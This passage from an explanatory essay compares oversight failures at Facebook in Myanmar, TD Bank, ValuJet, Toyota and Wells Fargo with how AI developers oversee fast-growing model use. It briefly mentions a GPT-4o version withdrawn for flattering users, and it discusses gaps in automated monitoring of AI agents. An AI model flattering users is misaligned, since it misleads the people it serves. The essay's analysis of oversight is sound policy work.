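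In early 2015, only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could read Burmese, Reuters later reported. Software was little help. Many phones in Myanmar displayed Burmese with a non-standard system of character codes, which caused errors in programs written for the standard one. Facebook's translation tool rendered a post that called for killing Muslims as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar", so a reviewer who relied on the tool would have had no reason to examine the post further.

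Journalists, researchers and local activists began warning Facebook in 2013. In July 2014 a false rumour of rape spread on the site and helped set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. The next year David Madden, a technology entrepreneur who worked in Myanmar, told employees at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the part radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument" for people spreading hatred, and called the company's response "slow and ineffective". They didn't measure how much of the violence Facebook posts caused. The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook existed, so better moderation might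 have saved some lives without preventing the campaign.

Facebook then removed the army chief's account and commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR. When it published the assessment in November 2018, it agreed that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using the site to incite violence. By then it had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers. It reported that its software had found 63% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar that summer before any user complained, up from 13% in late 2017. That was progress, but the figure covers only the posts Facebook removed, not those it missed.

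Facebook had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers in 2015 because it lacked managers who knew enough about Myanmar to see how urgently it needed more. Penrose's limit doesn't explain the shortage, since Burmese has more than 30 million native speakers and the company found dozens of reviewers within months once it tried.

### TD Bank's blind spots

American banks must look for signs of money laundering and report them. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, used software that compared transactions with suspicious patterns, called scenarios, and raised alerts for analysts to examine. In 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to crimes including conspiracy to launder money, and agreed to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, a detailed account of what had gone wrong.

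The bank's business had grown quickly in volume and risk, but its executives expected each department to keep its budget flat. Between financial years 2018 and 2021, the bank's profits rose by about 26%, while its spending on preventing money laundering in the United States fell.

From January 2018 to April 2024, the software didn't examine 92% of the bank's transactions. It left out most cheques and all domestic transfers through the main electronic network between banks. The unexamined transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, 74% of the total by value. Most may have been innocent, since they included low-risk payments, but the bank had no good way to tell. The bank added no new scenarios between 2014 and late 2022, and removed at least nine. Most of the changes executives approved reduced the number of alerts, and so the cost of reviewing them.

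In 2017 the bank started offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. It didn't monitor these payments until 2020, when it added them to two scenarios designed for bank wires, which flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. But a customer could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in thirty days, so hardly anyone could set off an alert. In 2021 the bank told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle with scenarios, which was true, though the scenarios were almost useless for that purpose. Its customers sent more than $75 billion through the service.

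Regulators fined TD Bank $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious activity. Over the next decade, regulators, outside consultants and the bank's own auditors repeatedly criticised its monitoring. Employees proposed new monitoring scenarios, but managers rejected or postponed them. In 2021, an employee asked what "the bad guys" would say about the bank, and a manager replied that they would call it an "easy target".

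Three criminal networks laundered about $671 million through TD Bank, and five of the bank's employees helped one of them. The largest network belonged to Da Ying Sze, who sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day and gave staff over $57,000 in gift cards. A branch manager complained to his superiors that his tellers were uncomfortable handling the transactions. Throughout 2020, one executive regularly received reports that showed accounts in Sze's network as extreme outliers. She was the only person receiving them, but she didn't read them carefully because she assumed that other executives were getting them too.

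The penalties came to $1.8 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, which also required the bank to repair its monitoring. The bank must keep an independent monitor for three years, Legal Newsline reports. A banking regulator separately barred the bank's American retail subsidiaries from growing beyond about $434 billion in assets.

TD Bank had people who understood the problem and knew roughly how to fix it, but its managers weren't willing to pay for the work. Training more experts wouldn't have fixed that. At ValuJet, by contrast, the people who could have noticed the danger were too few or in the wrong place.

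### Why four failures prove little

ValuJet, Toyota, Facebook and TD Bank are well-known cases because something went badly wrong at each. Companies that grow quickly without serious problems don't become the subject of hearings, so a list of failures can't show how often fast growth leads to failure.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 companies grow fast, and that five of them and nine of the other 900 cause a disaster. Fast growth then multiplies the risk by five, yet 95% of the fast growers cause no disaster. Now suppose instead that only 1% of fast growers cause a disaster, the same rate as among the rest. Growth then makes no difference to the risk, but a researcher who could search enough companies would still find four fast growers that caused disasters, and could present the same four cases.

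Hindsight makes these stories more persuasive than they should be. An investigator who searches a company's files after a disaster will almost always find a memo warning of it. Companies that never had a disaster probably have similar memos, but nobody looks for them.

Banks offer a way around this problem because thousands of them, good and bad, publish comparable accounts every year. *Loan Growth and Riskiness of Banks* (2010), by Daniel Foos, Lars Norden and Martin Weber, uses the accounts of more than 16,000 banks in 16 countries from 1997 to 2007. It compares each bank's loan growth with the typical rate in its country that year. Banks that had grown unusually fast set aside more money for bad loans over the following three years. They also earned less interest relative to their lending and had less capital to absorb losses.

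In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?* (2018), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz studied the shares of American banks from 1973 to 2014. They compared the quarter of banks whose lending had grown fastest over three years with the quarter whose lending had grown most slowly. Over the next three years, the fast growers' shares returned over 12 percentage points less, after adjustment for other characteristics that affect returns. Mergers didn't account for the difference. The fast growers set aside less for losses than other banks while their lending was growing, and had to set aside more later. Fahlenbrach and his colleagues think bankers and investors both underestimated the risk of the new loans.

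These studies support the claim that fast growth tends to come before trouble, at least in lending, much better than four disasters do. The delay matters too, because a bad loan looks like a good one until the borrower stops paying, so a bank can appear healthiest while making its worst decisions. A developer whose models have caused few known injuries during two years of rapid growth could also have problems that haven't appeared yet, or its models could be safe.

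But neither study measured oversight. A bank that wants to grow quickly may have to accept borrowers whom other banks have refused, and its loans would then go bad even if it had plenty of experienced credit officers. The results are also averages. Falling behind by 12 percentage points disappoints shareholders, but most of these banks didn't collapse.

### An airline that kept up and a bank that had to wait

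Ryanair, an Irish low-fare airline, carried about 5 million passengers a year in the late 1990s and more than 180 million in the year to March 2024, and had not had a fatal crash by then. Like ValuJet, it grew by selling cheap tickets, but its passenger numbers took 25 years to grow roughly 36-fold, while ValuJet's fleet grew 26-fold in two and a half years. Ryanair also flew almost entirely Boeing 737s, so the mechanics and pilots it trained one year could still use that training the next.

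This fits Penrose's view that firms can become very large if they give people time to learn. It's modest evidence, though, because fatal crashes are so rare that an airline with mediocre oversight might also have avoided one, and Ryanair benefited from European regulators and decades of earlier accident investigations. A developer also can't easily copy Ryanair's approach, because Ryanair grew by repeating the same activity, while a general-purpose model enters new fields as it gains users.

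Regulators can also force a company to wait. Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, gave its branch staff such demanding sales targets that they opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, roughly $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had improved its management and controls. The bank could still serve customers, but it had to shrink one business to expand another.

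The cap on Wells Fargo's assets lasted until June 2025. During that time, the assets of its rival JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion. At TD Bank, money spent on monitoring had looked like lost profit. Wells Fargo, by contrast, could grow again only by improving its controls, so the managers most eager to expand had a reason to pay for them.

The Federal Reserve eventually decided that Wells Fargo's controls were good enough, but nobody can know whether they would have improved as much without the cap. Seven years is also a long time for a cap to last, and such limits can hurt people who did nothing wrong. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed the cap so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

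A limit on growth helps only if overseers use the extra time to look in the right places. ValuJet had been under such a limit for ten weeks when one of its aircraft crashed. The FAA inspected the airline hundreds of times in those weeks, but it didn't send anyone to inspect SabreTech, ValuJet's maintenance contractor, as part of its oversight of ValuJet.

A regulator that wanted to limit a developer's growth would also have to choose what to measure. Bank assets are fairly easy to add up, but a cap on a developer's users would exclude people with harmless questions, and a cap on computing power wouldn't distinguish between using a model for recipes and using it for prescriptions. Limiting the fields in which a developer may sell its model would fit the problem better, though customers could still use the model in a prohibited field without telling anyone.

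### From history to AI developers

People who cite such cases as a warning about AI usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Good oversight needs experienced people, who take time to train.
2. Use of a product can grow faster than an organisation can add such people.
3. When it does, serious harm goes unnoticed or uncorrected for longer.
4. The use of AI models is outgrowing their developers' oversight in this way.

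If all four are true, developers are probably overlooking serious harm now, or will be soon. Each of them is open to doubt.

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model that has learned to recognise a dangerous dose, which an airline can't do with a trained mechanic. If AI can do most of the reviewing, Penrose's limit applies only to the much smaller group who design and check the reviews. This is the best reason to think that AI developers will avoid the oversight failures of earlier companies, but it depends on how well AI reviewers work, which outsiders can't yet judge. Even a fully automated system can fail. TD Bank's software ran every day for years but checked for the wrong things, because nobody with both the knowledge and the authority updated it. A developer may therefore need far fewer experts than an airline does, but it still needs someone who knows each field.

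Developers don't have to train those experts from scratch either. Hospitals and universities have already trained the doctors, so the developer only has to teach them about its product. Facebook's quick recruitment of Burmese speakers suggests that this kind of shortage can end within months once managers realise they have it.

Oversight can grow with use, because the organisations that deploy a model can also check its work. When a hospital adopts a model, the number of doctors able to notice a wrong dose grows along with the number of letters the model writes. ValuJet also spread its work among many companies, and the NTSB insisted that an airline can't delegate its responsibility for safety to its contractors. But a hospital treats its own patients, so it has more reason to be careful than ValuJet's contractor SabreTech, which repaired aircraft for another company's passengers. This argument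 doesn't cover people who use a model at home.

Growth in users must also slow. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and three more doublings would exceed the world's population. Oversight could catch up once the number of users levelled off, but the same people could still give a model more work and more kinds of work.

A gap in oversight seems less likely to cause lasting harm in software than in cars, because a developer that discovers a fault late may still be able to correct it everywhere at once. Toyota had to persuade millions of owners to bring their cars to a dealer, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o without users having to do anything.

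Central control is an advantage where the developer runs the model, but it shortens only the time between the decision to fix a fault and the repair. At Toyota and TD Bank, much of the delay came before that decision, while employees knew about a problem and their superiors did nothing. Central control can also spread faults. Every hospital that uses a popular model receives a bad update on the same day, whereas SabreTech's mistake endangered one flight.

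It is hardest to establish whether AI developers are in this position. Anthropic's customers have multiplied far faster than its staff, but OpenAI's workforce has grown almost as fast as its user numbers. Developers have also taken steps that the four companies in these cases took only when forced, such as delaying their own products and letting in outside evaluators. An optimist could say that they have learned from history, though these steps mostly concern catastrophic dangers. The large developers haven't published how many people review ordinary use, a figure that would do much to settle the question.

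### The closest resemblances

Facebook's experience in Myanmar is the closest match to a general-purpose model entering a new field. The company released one product everywhere, people used it in ways its designers hadn't planned, and almost nobody at headquarters could recognise a dangerous post. A reviewer who reads a fluent but wrong answer about kidney disease is in much the same position as one who reads a dangerous Burmese post mistranslated as a remark about a rainbow. The comparison is weaker on harm, because Facebook carried messages that people had written to one another, while a model writes the answer itself, so its developer has more control over what it says and more responsibility for it.

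TD Bank is the best example of how automated monitoring can fail. Like a developer, it had far too many events for people to read, used software to pick out the suspicious ones and had to decide how many false alarms to accept. Its treatment of Zelle is a particularly useful warning, because a developer could easily launch a new agent, leave it under classifiers designed for chat and truthfully report that the agent was monitored. But TD Bank had all the records it needed and chose not to examine them, whereas zero data retention can leave a developer with no records to examine.

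The ValuJet case is the closest parallel to the way developers share work with other companies. The airline, the contractor, the agencies and two sets of inspectors could each see part of what was happening in Miami, but nobody put the parts together. A wrong dose that passes through a developer, a software company and a hospital could go unnoticed in the same way. A developer is in one respect worse placed than ValuJet, which chose SabreTech, could inspect it and could have taken its aircraft elsewhere. The developer may not even know which hospitals are using its model.

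Toyota is the least similar case in terms of repairs, but its handling of complaints is relevant to any company that makes decisions far from its customers. Drivers in America knew their cars were accelerating unexpectedly, but the people who could order a recall were in Japan. A nurse who reports a bad dose through a chatbot's feedback button knows even less about who will read the report.
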